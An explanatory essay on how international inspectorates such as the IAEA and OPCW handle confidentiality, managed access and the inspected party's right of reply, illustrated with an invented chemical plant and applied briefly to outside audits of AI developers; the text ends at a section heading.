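# Confidentiality and right-of-reply rules in international inspections, and their use in audits of AI developers

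## How an inspection produces secrets, findings and a report

In an inspection, people who do not work for the owner of a site, a set of records or a technical system examine it and report on whether the owner follows some rule. Confidentiality rules set what the inspectors may see and what they may take away, and right-of-reply rules set how the owner may answer what they write. States have developed such rules for nuclear plants and chemical factories, and legislatures have developed them for company accounts, public spending, air accidents and prisons. The same questions now arise for companies that develop advanced AI.

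The inspectorate is the body that carries out the inspection and writes the report. The inspected party is the state, company or public body whose sites, records or systems it examines. Inspectors are usually sent because a question can't be settled from outside, so they have to learn things that the inspected party would rather keep secret. The inspectorate then holds those secrets too.

### The main inspectorates

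The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its Statute, in force since 1957, authorises these checks, which are called safeguards. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept them on all its peaceful nuclear activities (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). The inspected party is therefore a state, even when the inspectors visit a company's plant. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, 2025), and the agency made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025 (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). Its findings go to the Board of Governors, a body of member states that can act on non-compliance.

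The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Governments declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the OPCW sends inspectors to check the declarations. It had carried out 4,007 of these industrial inspections by September 2019, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019). By then, no state had ever asked for a challenge inspection, which any member may demand at short notice in another member's territory. Inspectors report to the Director-General, who takes serious doubts to an Executive Council of member states. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out that the Convention also has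 an annex on confidential information, which is as binding as its articles.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would add another inspectorate in Vienna, with its own Executive Council and Technical Secretariat (treaty text, Parliament of Canada). A state that suspected a secret explosion could request an on-site inspection, and the Executive Council would decide on the request (treaty text, CTBTO 2023). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, every member would have an equal right to verify and an equal duty to accept verification. But the treaty has not entered into force, and its detailed rules have been tested only in exercises, never in an actual inspection.

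Audits are similar to inspections but more familiar. A financial auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's accounts, as company or securities law requires. The firm gives shareholders a short public opinion on whether the accounts are sound and reports the details to the board. Public-sector auditors, such as the UK's National Audit Office or the US Government Accountability Office, examine ministries and agencies under statute and report to the legislature, usually in public.

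### From mandate to report at one chemical plant

In this invented example, a company runs a chemical plant at Eastmere, in the United Kingdom. The plant makes a plastics ingredient listed in Schedule 2 of the Convention, which covers chemicals that have limited commercial use and could also serve in weapons. Eastmere undersells its rivals because of its catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. The recipe for the catalyst is a trade secret.

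The rules that Eastmere faces are real and come from the treaty's Verification Annex (available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*) and the UK government's advice to British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

An inspection starts with a mandate, a written order from the Director-General that names the site, the team and the aims. At Eastmere the inspectors are to check that the declared figures are right, that nobody diverts the declared chemical to a forbidden purpose, and that the site makes no undeclared chemicals from Schedule 1, the list that contains the warfare agents themselves. Inspectors may not go beyond the mandate, so it is also the first confidentiality rule. They may ask for the catalyst recipe only if they cannot meet one of those aims without it.

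The team, usually two to four people, arrives with little or no knowledge of the site. It has a right of unimpeded access and chooses what to look at. Eastmere can respond with managed access, which means agreed limits on what inspectors see, with a duty to satisfy them by other means. Staff may cover the unit that doses the catalyst, or log off the computer beside it, but they must still show that nothing forbidden happens there. The UK government advises firms to use such measures sparingly, since a plant that routinely conceals things will attract suspicion and more questions.

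The inspectors collect photographs, samples and records, and conduct interviews. Plant staff or government officials take the photographs, and normally the samples, at the inspectors' request. Much of the work is arithmetic, such as checking a mass balance, in which the opening stock of the declared chemical plus whatever the plant made or bought must equal what it sold, consumed, lost and still has. If Eastmere began the year with 4 tonnes, made 60, sold 55 and lost 1, the inspectors should find 8 tonnes in the tanks.

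The catalyst is not part of that calculation, but an inspection can still lead to questions about it, because a better catalyst gets more product out of the same raw material. An inspector who sees a plant make 60 tonnes from raw material that would give any other plant 50 may suspect that purchase records are missing, and will ask a foreman what is in the catalyst. Under the Verification Annex, the government's representative may object that the question is irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing, and the team may record a refusal, with any explanation, in its report.

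The team writes up its preliminary findings within a day of finishing the inspection. Eastmere's managers and the British officials who escort the team read a draft, point out mistakes and sensitive business information, and suggest changes. The team leader then signs the document and takes it to The Hague, where he or she discusses it with superiors and may still change it. The UK government therefore tells plants to check the final report against the preliminary one.

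The final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance and an account of how well the state cooperated. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations. The inspectorate sends the report to the inspected state, annexes any written comments the state returns promptly, and passes everything to the Director-General. That last step is an example of circulation, which here means giving a report to a defined group. Publication means making a report available to anyone, and inspection reports are never published because the Verification Annex makes them confidential. The public can learn how many plants the OPCW has inspected, but not what it found at Eastmere.

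All these rights of reply belong to the British government, because the Convention is a treaty between states. An OPCW report template reproduced by the UK government has an annex for replies titled "Comments from the inspected State Party". Eastmere can comment because British officials choose to let it. A company whose government was indifferent or embarrassed might have much less opportunity to reply.

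### Four distinctions

Withholding keeps information from the inspectorate, while redaction removes it from a report after the inspectorate has seen it. People often confuse the two because both keep information from some reader. If Eastmere refuses to show the recipe, the inspectors must explain the surprising yield some other way or leave it unexplained, which weakens their conclusion. If they read the recipe, satisfy themselves and then cut it from the report, their conclusion rests on the full evidence, although readers see less of it. However, Eastmere then has to trust several foreigners with its most valuable secret.

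If the company withholds its sales ledger, the inspectors cannot close the mass balance and could record an "uncertainty", the most serious of the three grades of discrepancy that the UK government describes. Such a finding suggests to every other member state that Britain is in breach of the treaty, and it can lead to the company's prosecution in Britain.

A right of comment lets the inspected party see a draft and propose corrections, which the inspectorate may refuse. A right of consent would let it stop the report. The difference matters only when the two sides disagree. Under the Verification Annex, the government's representative countersigns the preliminary findings only to show that he has taken notice of them. British practice sounds more accommodating: the UK government says the team issues its preliminary findings report (PFR) "once the draft PFR has been agreed". Suppose the draft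 records that Eastmere took nine hours to produce its ledger, and the company wants the line removed. If the company has only a right of comment, the inspectors can refuse and sign the report with the line in it. A right of consent would give the company editorial control, the power to decide the final wording and conclusions.

Eastmere does have something close to a right of consent over secrecy. The plant has to agree to the confidentiality marking on the preliminary report, and the team can't take documents off the site without the plant's permission. So an inspected party can have a strong say over who reads a finding but only a weak say over its content. Negotiators who treat "control of the report" as a single issue tend to miss this difference.

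A correction changes the inspectorate's own text, while an annexed reply is a statement by the inspected party that is attached to the report and leaves that text unchanged. If the draft gives a reactor a capacity of 50 cubic metres when it holds 5, Eastmere wants a correction, and no later reader needs to know about the mistake. A reply is more suitable for the dispute over the nine hours. The company may accept the figure but say that a fire drill explains it, while the inspectors doubt that explanation, and a reply lets the reader see both accounts. A long series of corrections in the inspected party's favour can soften a report without leaving a trace. A reply leaves any error in the main text and may itself contain secrets that nobody has checked for.

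The difference between circulation and publication matters most for the catalyst recipe. If doubts about Eastmere persist, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, which includes governments whose chemical industries compete with Eastmere. Circulating the recipe can therefore do commercial harm even if it is never published. Publication would reveal it to all other competitors too, and could not be undone.

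In nuclear safeguards, circulating a report to the IAEA's Board of Governors is separate from publishing it. The Board asked for a full assessment of Iran's unresolved nuclear questions, and the Director General addressed the resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), to the Board. In its *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board that September, the US government asked for the Director General's report on Iran to be made public, which would have been unnecessary if circulation had already made it public. The IAEA routinely publishes a yearly Safeguards Statement on its website, covering the agency's work as a whole.

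This reticence may have benefits beyond protecting secrets. Drawing on disputes under the chemical and biological weapons treaties, the Open Nuclear Network (2024) argues that states build confidence more easily in private than they resolve concerns in public, because a formal public process gives them a platform they can misuse. However, its evidence concerns requests for clarification between governments, so it applies less well to a routine report on a plant. The drawback of reticence is that outsiders who cannot read a report have to take the inspectorate's word for it.

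### Kinds of secret

The recipe is a commercial secret. It is valuable because rivals don't have it, its owner is free to reveal it, and it will be worth little once someone invents a better catalyst. Redaction suits it well because a few inspectors under a duty of silence can read it without hurting Eastmere, as long as it stays out of the report.

Security secrets include the guards' rounds and the location of the site's most toxic stock. A thief or an attacker could use such information, and an OPCW report can contain some of it, since the template that the UK government reproduces has a line for the plant's security features. At a military site, an inspector who is a citizen of a hostile state may do harm just by learning a secret. Only managed access or withholding the information can prevent that, because redaction happens after the inspector has learned it.

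Inspectors also visit first-aid rooms, where they may come across workers' medical records. These are personal secrets that belong to the workers, so Eastmere can waive secrecy for its recipe but not for a fitter's blood test. A rule that requires only the company's permission for disclosure would therefore fail to protect the fitter. Removing names often solves the problem, but if a plant has only one fitter, the job title is enough to identify them.

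A letter from Eastmere's lawyers about whether it should have declared a certain batch is legally privileged, meaning that a court will not force the company to hand it over. In many legal systems, a company that shows such a letter to an outsider risks losing the privilege, and an opponent in a lawsuit could then demand the letter. Redacting it afterwards would not restore the privilege. The company therefore needs to withhold privileged papers, and inspectors need another way to learn the facts discussed in them.

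Finally, some knowledge is dangerous in itself, such as a short way of turning Eastmere's product into a nerve agent. The inspectors might work this out before the company did. Publishing it would be unsafe even with the owner's permission, and it would stay unsafe as the years passed. A rule that opened all reports after ten years, though reasonable for the recipe, would therefore be reckless for the nerve agent method. The duty of silence must also bind the inspected party, because its annexed reply could reveal the method as easily as the report could.

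A single scale of secrecy does not show these differences. The report forms in the OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) carry one of four markings, from "unclassified" to "highly protected". The marking shows how closely to guard the document but not the reason for the restriction, which determines who may lift it and when.

### Outside audits of AI developers

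An outside audit of an AI developer is the same kind of examination. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it, for the most advanced developers, as rigorous third-party checking of a company's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. That information may include a model's inner workings, how the company trained it, how computing power is divided between projects, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Every kind of secret found at Eastmere has a counterpart here: training methods, defences against theft of the model, users' conversations, lawyers' advice, and test results that show how to make a model help with a weapon. The auditors' authority differs from that of the inspectors, because access to non-public material usually rests on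 individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. They would give its board the full report and outsiders a summary or a redacted version.

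## The inspectorate's duty to keep what it learns secret

Once the inspectors leave Eastmere, the company cannot control what they do with what they have learned, so it depends on rules that bind the inspectors and the organisation that employs them. The IAEA and the OPCW both generally ban disclosure but list exceptions, and much of the argument about these rules concerns the exceptions.

### The ban in the nuclear agreements

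The IAEA's older safeguards rules date from the 1960s and cover particular plants and materials, not a whole country. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints them as INFCIRC/66. Paragraph 13 requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". It also forbids staff to disclose confidential information to anyone except the Director General and colleagues he authorises to have it for their safeguards work.

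Under paragraph 14, the agency itself may not "publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" what it learns through safeguards, with three exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it, but only as far as its safeguards duties require. The Board may publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards, and may publish more only if every state directly concerned agrees.

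INFCIRC/153, from 1972, is the model for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its paragraph 5 repeats the ban and the exception for the Board and staff, but it narrows the exceptions for publication. The Board may publish only summarised information on nuclear material, and only if the states directly concerned agree. The inspected state can therefore block publication, but it can't block what the Board sees. The Board may be given information only "to the extent necessary", and paragraph 5 doesn't name anyone to judge what is necessary. In practice the Director General has to make that judgement whenever he writes a report.

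The Additional Protocol is an optional supplement that gives the agency more information and wider access. Article 15 of the model text, which the Board approved in 1997, requires "a stringent regime" to protect confidential information. The regime must include principles for handling this information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

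Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, traced this article through its drafts. The first two drafts had no article on secrecy, though the preamble to the second mentioned the agency's obligation to protect confidential information. The third draft added a one-sentence article. Japan then pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on the subject, and other states asked for more. Spain wanted the text to spell out the agency's responsibility if information leaked. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea proposed an independent commission to monitor the regime. None of these three proposals was adopted. The agency's Secretariat argued that practical measures needed constant updating and so did not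 belong in a treaty. That is reasonable, but it leaves much of the protection in internal rules, which are easier to change than a treaty.

### Classification and need-to-know at the OPCW

The treaty itself binds the chemical inspectorate to secrecy. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure could damage that state or the working of the Convention. The OPCW's 1997 Policy on Confidentiality, which the member states revised in 2017 (OPCW, 2017), adds details, including three levels of confidentiality based on the harm that a leak would do to the Convention, a state, a company or a citizen.

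| Level | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to their interests | Routine confidential letters, general reports on verification |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished information about production processes |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, process flow diagrams, site photographs, lists of customers |

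Eastmere's recipe would be classified as highly protected. The report on the plant would normally be classified one level lower, which is possible only if it omits the recipe.

A state chooses the classification level of the information it supplies. If it hands over something sensitive without a marking, the Director-General assigns a provisional level and consults the state. During an inspection, however, inspectors must treat unmarked sensitive information as highly protected until the state tells them otherwise. For the Secretariat's own documents, the author proposes a level and the Director-General decides. A classification has no time limit unless the state sets one, and the Secretariat can't lower the level of a state's information without the state's written consent.

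This arrangement gives states a reason to classify too much, since they choose the classification level and the Secretariat bears most of the cost of guarding the material. To limit this, the policy bars states from using a classification to conceal a violation or to block information that the Convention entitles other states to receive.

A separate principle, need-to-know, determines who may read a document, whatever its level. Readers must need the information for a task, and seniority alone does not entitle anyone to see it. An inspector who works on Brazilian plants would have no right to read the Eastmere file. The Secretariat must record each time an employee consults confidential material. It must also give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see information about that state.

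The need-to-know principle can also widen access. Every member state needs to know enough to be assured that the others are complying, so the OPCW must routinely give all of them certain data, including each state's declarations, whatever the classification. This entitles 192 other governments to see the declared data about Eastmere, though its owners may expect the principle only to restrict access.

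Inspectors also learn things by accident. At Eastmere they might glimpse a whiteboard with a plan for a new product unrelated to the Convention. They must not write the plan down or pass it on. The policy also counts chemicals in dust and on clothing as information, because someone could analyse them later. Inspectors may therefore have to change their clothes or leave a contaminated instrument behind.

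### Staff who leave

Each member of the OPCW's staff signs a secrecy agreement that lasts through their employment and for five years afterwards. A separate rule in the OPCW's annex forbids disclosure "even after termination of their functions" and sets no end date, so the treaty still binds inspectors after their individual agreements expire.

The IAEA's staff have a similar duty under Staff Regulation 1.06. They may not reveal unpublished information they know through their position, or use it for private advantage. These obligations "shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat".

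Such a duty is difficult to enforce against a former employee. The OPCW can issue a written censure, bar the person from future employment, or take away financial entitlements such as those from its Provident Fund. These penalties might worry an official near retirement but would matter much less to a chemist whom a competitor had hired at twice the salary. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that during the negotiations on the Additional Protocol, Brazil argued for giving the agency less information because inspectors who broke confidence after leaving would be difficult to prosecute.

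### After a breach

Suppose a rival of Eastmere begins to sell plastics made with the same catalyst, and Eastmere suspects an inspector. The company cannot file a complaint with the OPCW itself, so it has to persuade the British government to file one. The Director-General must investigate if a government alleges a breach or if, even without a complaint, he has sufficient indication that someone has violated the rules.

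Under the OPCW's policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, whatever the intention or the consequences. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation, even if nothing is disclosed. The Director-General first decides whether there is a prima facie case, meaning evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable person to find a violation. If there is, he informs the Executive Council. He may suspend the suspect or cut off their access to files while he interviews staff, examines records and asks governments how they handled the information. If he has no result after three months, he should issue a progress report.

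The people directly involved and the government that complained receive the full final report, and other member states may ask for a version without the confidential details. If the Director-General finds no breach, the report should include a statement exonerating the accused employee or state.

If he finds a serious breach, he may waive immunity, the legal protection that normally keeps courts from trying international officials for what they do in their work. The policy reserves waivers for cases in which he has established both individual responsibility and actual damage. National courts could then act, but only if national law provided grounds for a case. Before the Convention came into force, an expert group recommended that the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW repeat its request that states study how their courts might exercise jurisdiction after a waiver. The repetition suggests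 that the question was still open. The policy now requires member states to take appropriate legal action "to the extent possible", which allows for states whose law has no suitable offence.

A government dissatisfied with the Director-General's report may turn to the Confidentiality Commission. The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. They try mediation first and, if it fails, write a report with non-binding recommendations. The Commission can issue a binding decision only in a dispute between two member states that have both agreed to arbitration, so Britain, for example, could not obtain one against the OPCW.

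Under the treaty annex, the OPCW is also not liable for breaches by its staff. If an inspector sold the recipe, Eastmere might lose its whole advantage over its rivals and be able to sue only the inspector, and only if the Director-General had waived immunity. Few inspectors could pay for the loss. The OPCW has an obvious reason to want this clause, since its members fund it and would otherwise be paying damages to one another. But the clause means the OPCW doesn't have to pay for a leak, even though it is best able to prevent one.

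The IAEA's model agreement has no such exclusion. Under paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the state and the agency settle claims for damage from safeguards, other than damage from a nuclear incident, "in accordance with international law". Paragraph 22 lets either side take most unresolved disputes about the agreement to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. On paper, a state therefore has a stronger remedy against the IAEA than against the OPCW, although the OPCW has much more elaborate procedures for investigating a leak. In both systems, the claim belongs to the state, not the company.

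### Accident records and the public interest

Neither inspectorate has a general exception for disclosure in the public interest. If a court wanted an inspector's notes on Eastmere, their release under the OPCW's rules would depend on the British government's consent or a decision of the member states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, sets a different rule for air accident investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention.

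Accident investigators collect cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and medical records. Annex 13 restricts the use of these records to the investigation unless a state-designated authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm it is likely to do, at home and abroad, to the present investigation or future ones. For example, if a prosecutor wants the recording of a captain who admitted a mistake to his co-pilot, the authority has to weigh the trial's need for the recording against the risk that pilots elsewhere will say less to investigators once they hear that a court has used it.

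The test improves on a rule of consent because it gives weight to people other than the owner of the secret and requires someone to identify the harm that disclosure would do. Its weakness is that nobody can measure how many future witnesses will keep quiet. An authority can overestimate that harm and never release anything, or underestimate it because the trial is urgent and the future witnesses are hypothetical. The inspected party also can't know in advance what will stay secret, and a company such as Eastmere may care about that certainty more than anything else.

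### Secrecy as the price of access

The usual defence of all these rules is that secrecy is the price of access. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Inspectors need information that they can get only with the inspected party's cooperation.
2. The inspected party will cooperate less if it expects disclosure to hurt it.
3. A credible duty of secrecy reduces that expectation.
4. The extra access is worth more than the public scrutiny that secrecy prevents.

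If all four are true, an inspectorate should promise secrecy and keep the promise.

The record of the Additional Protocol supports the claim that states care about disclosure. Rosenthal and colleagues say Article 15 drew attention because states would have to provide substantially more information. According to a paper for the IAEA's General Conference, the Board had expressed concern even before the drafting committee met that the new measures should be subject to strict confidentiality. The same bargain applies to companies. When an American firm asks to keep information from the IAEA, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, weighs the firm's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate, and considers the IAEA's duty of secrecy. A strong duty of secrecy at the IAEA therefore gives the NRC a reason to refuse the firm's request.

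This evidence shows that states asked for secrecy when they gave up information, but not that they would have refused access without it. Parties to a negotiation commonly ask for more than they need. The argument is also weaker where the law compels cooperation. For instance, an airline can't refuse to hand over a flight recorder, though its pilots can still choose what to say while being recorded.

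The comparison between access and public scrutiny has the least support, because the negotiating record doesn't address it. Representatives of the states under inspection wrote these rules, and nobody represented the neighbours of a chemical plant or anyone else who might have preferred a less thorough inspection with a public result. Inspectorates also sometimes use the argument to justify more secrecy than it supports. It gives them a good reason to keep Eastmere's recipe secret, but only a weak reason to withhold whether Eastmere passed.

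### The Biological Weapons Convention protocol

If secrecy helps inspectors gain access, stricter secrecy should help them gain more. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and in the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to create one. The negotiators borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention but made the secrecy rules stricter.

Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV: Confidentiality Provisions*, compared the draft of early 2000 with the chemical rules. Under the draft, staff would have signed secrecy agreements with no time limit, whereas the OPCW's agreements last for five years after employment ends. Staff would also have needed the Director-General's explicit approval to speak to the press about their work, give a talk or publish an article. The draft would have allowed a waiver of immunity for any breach, while the OPCW's annex allows one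 only for serious breaches. It also contained a waiver of the organisation's own immunity, still in square brackets because negotiators had not agreed on it. Pearson and Sims worried that the negotiators were specifying too much and might unduly constrain the future organisation, but judged that it could still work.

The protocol failed despite these concessions. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and gave the risk to confidential business information as one of its reasons. The American pharmaceutical industry had opposed routine visits to its plants. Its difficulty was partly that a living production strain can copy itself, so a small sample may contain most of what makes a process valuable, whereas a stolen recipe still has to be put into practice. An inspectorate's promise of secrecy does little to reassure a company that fears losing the sample.

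The chemical industry has trade secrets too, and it accepted inspection. Its American trade association helped with the negotiations and supported ratification, and the OPCW had carried out thousands of industrial inspections by 2019. If firms with secrets like Eastmere's can tolerate inspections, the drug companies' fears may have been exaggerated.

This reply is strong but not conclusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, so American chemical firms would have lost exports if their country had stayed out. Drug companies had much less to lose by refusing the biological protocol. The United States also had objections that no secrecy rule could have resolved, including that inspections would not catch cheats and might expose its defences against biological attack. The protocol's failure is therefore poor evidence that secrecy is useless.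 It suggests that a promise of secrecy works best when the inspected party has another reason to admit inspectors, and works badly when that party fears what the inspectors themselves will see more than any later leak.

### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries. They also gave it intelligence, because Iraq was hiding weapons and the commission had no spies of its own. Nobody seriously disputes this much. Former inspectors have described how the commission listened to Iraqi communications to learn what Iraq was moving before inspectors arrived.

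In early 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported a more damaging allegation, that the United States had used the commission's work to collect intelligence for its own purposes. Many of their sources were unnamed officials. Iraq had been alleging espionage for years. Richard Butler, who led the commission, denied that it had spied for any government. The reports and his denial could both be true, since a government can exploit an inspectorate without telling its head.

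No secrecy agreement would have solved this problem, because an expert on loan also has a home employer and will return to it. The body that replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999 hired its inspectors as United Nations staff, which was a better solution than another secrecy agreement. The OPCW and the IAEA also employ their inspectors directly.

### The Douma documents

Dozens of people died in an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two months later, an internal engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector appeared online. The inspector thought it more likely that someone had placed two gas cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. WikiLeaks later published internal emails in which another inspector objected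 to the way managers had edited an earlier draft.

Investigators appointed by the Director-General reported in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. He accepted the finding and added that the two were not whistle-blowers, had played limited parts in the work and had incomplete evidence. The inquiry examined the leak, not the chemistry, so it could not settle the allegation that managers had suppressed evidence. A separate OPCW team concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force. Critics of the original report did not accept that conclusion either.

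The case weakens the argument that inspectorates must keep secrets to gain access. Syria, the inspected party, welcomed the contents of the leaks and did not complain that they had exposed its secrets. The rules were protecting the inspectorate's internal deliberations, which the OPCW's policy also covers where openness might hamper the organisation's work. Such protection is reasonable, because experts argue more freely when they don't expect their early views to be published. But that is a different reason from securing access, and the protection gives managers a power they could abuse. Because an unauthorised disclosure is a breach whatever its motive, an inspector who sincerely believes that a report is wrong has no lawful way to tell the public.

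### Iran and the IAEA

Iran's complaints concern the reports that the IAEA routinely sends to governments. *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic* (2021), known as INFCIRC/954, contains an Iranian letter that the IAEA circulated at Iran's request, which does not imply that the agency agreed with it. In it, Iran traces the grievance back to 2005, when it protested that Western media regularly obtained the Director General's confidential reports before the Board had met to discuss them.

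Iran makes four main complaints in the letter. It says the reports contain too much detail, down to grams of nuclear material. It objects that more than 1,000 people from all the member states can read them on a restricted website called GovAtom, although the safeguards agreement mentions only the Board. It also objects that the Board has made reports public without its consent, and it alleges that former officials, including a past head of the safeguards department, have violated their continuing duty of silence. Iran asked for a say over publication, a "confidential" stamp on every report and a commission like the OPCW's.

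Iran has a case on the wording of the agreement. Paragraph 5 of the model requires the consent of the states concerned before the Board publishes even summarised information. It permits disclosure to the Board but not to the whole membership, so if Iran describes the website correctly, the agency shares information more widely than the paragraph allows. Iran's complaint about detail is weaker, because the Board has to decide whether the agency can rule out the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and it can hardly do so without figures.

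The accusations against individuals are unproven. The letter gives no details of what the former official allegedly revealed. Early press reports show that somebody leaked, but with so many readers the source could as easily be a government as an inspector. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no violation of the agency's duty. They worked for an American government laboratory and were writing a history of a negotiation, so their remark doesn't clear the agency of complaints that Iran had been making since 2005.

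The dispute became more bitter in 2025. In June, shortly before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, Iranian media claimed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. The claim relied on documents that Iran said its intelligence service had captured. By then, the IAEA had accused Iran of obtaining and studying the agency's confidential documents.

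The agency had already given its general defence during the negotiations of 1996, before this dispute began. Its Secretariat told member states that effective secrecy rules already existed, that it was strengthening them, and that a state with a claim against the agency could pursue it under international law. In its letter, Iran asked for meetings, investigations and a new commission, but not for arbitration.

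## Limits on what inspectors may see and take away

A promise of confidentiality does little for a company that fears the inspectors' visit itself, as the drug companies did. Managed access addresses that fear by limiting what inspectors may see, copy or remove at the site. The inspected party must still satisfy the inspectors by other means, because otherwise the limits would simply let it withhold information.

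Three treaty texts set out the idea in detail. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol applies to the extra visits the protocol allows the IAEA to make, including to places with no nuclear material. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) governs challenge inspections. The test-ban treaty's protocol, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), governs the search for a suspected explosion. Some of Part X also matters at ordinary plants. The National Authority CWC's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for Indian escorts, tells them to use Part X's managed access rules when inspectors at certain Schedule 2 plants ask to go beyond the usual areas.

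### The tools

Under Part X, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers from offices and switch off instruments that display data, as well as cover equipment and log off computers. A sheet over Eastmere's catalyst unit would hide its settings but still show its size and where its pipes lead, which may be all the inspectors need. If they need more, staff can lift part of the sheet, or let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway. In exceptional cases, the state may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site, so that fewer foreigners learn the secret. The rest of the team then has to rely on what those inspectors report.

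Another tool is random selective access, in which the state asks the inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms. Because the inspectors choose, the state can't steer them to the innocent ones. If a site has *N* rooms, *m* of them contain evidence of a violation and the inspectors pick *n* at random, their chance of entering at least one of the guilty rooms is

$$1-\binom{N-m}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

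If inspectors pick five of 20 rooms at random, they have a 72% chance of picking at least one that contains prohibited work when four rooms do, but only a 25% chance when one does. The method is therefore much more likely to find a production line spread over a building than a single small laboratory.

Escorts accompany the inspectors everywhere. Under the test-ban protocol, they may watch everything the team does, as long as they don't delay the team. The Indian manual requires escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and also to clear up the inspectors' doubts, two tasks that can conflict. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) forbids inspectors to operate a facility or to direct its staff to carry out a particular operation.

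Under the test-ban protocol, as at Eastmere, the inspected state may take the photographs that the inspectors request. It may examine every picture and keep any that show sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection. It may also place a picture under joint seal inside its territory, which preserves the evidence and prevents either side from opening it unnoticed. The inspectors lose some independence because the photographer works for the party under suspicion. However, they stand beside the photographer and can see whether the picture matches the scene.

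A sample can reveal more than a photograph, because a full chemical analysis of residue from Eastmere's reactor might identify the catalyst. Part X therefore lets the state restrict the analysis to whether the sample contains chemicals from the Convention's three schedules or their breakdown products. An instrument can compare the sample with a library of those chemicals and display only the matches. But the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and this test finds only the listed ones. For example, the Novichok nerve agents were not listed until 2020, two years after someone used one in Salisbury, England.

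The test-ban protocol also requires inspectors to analyse samples on site whenever possible, and the inspected state's representatives may watch. The team may send a sample abroad only if it shows that it can't do the necessary work on site, and at least two designated laboratories must then analyse the sample. The state may keep a portion of each sample, which it can test if it disputes the result.

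Inspectors can also be allowed to read documents without taking copies. Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, lets a state keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, provided the agency can examine it there and readily return to it. In the United States, a company can ask for this treatment under the NRC's regulation *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. When it submits the information, it must identify the document or part of the document concerned and give full reasons. If the NRC agrees, it names a place where the document will stay available to inspectors. A ruling that the public may not see a document does not automatically prevent it from being sent to the IAEA. The regulation also lets the NRC withhold some information from the IAEA entirely where the safeguards agreements permit it.

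Letting inspectors read a document but not copy it protects the owner against a stolen file or a careless email, though inspectors can still remember what they read. It also makes their work harder to check, because their superiors can't consult the document at headquarters and have to trust the inspectors' notes.

Finally, the inspected state can close off areas. A test-ban inspection may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, and the state may restrict access to up to 50 square kilometres of that, in separate sites of no more than four square kilometres each. Inspectors may place equipment up to the boundary of a restricted site and look at all the open ground inside. Even in the largest square site, the centre is only a kilometre from the boundary, and an underground explosion can cause aftershocks that sensors detect from farther away. Inspections under a rule like this would be much less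 useful against a violation that instruments can't detect from outside the site.

### The duty to show compliance another way

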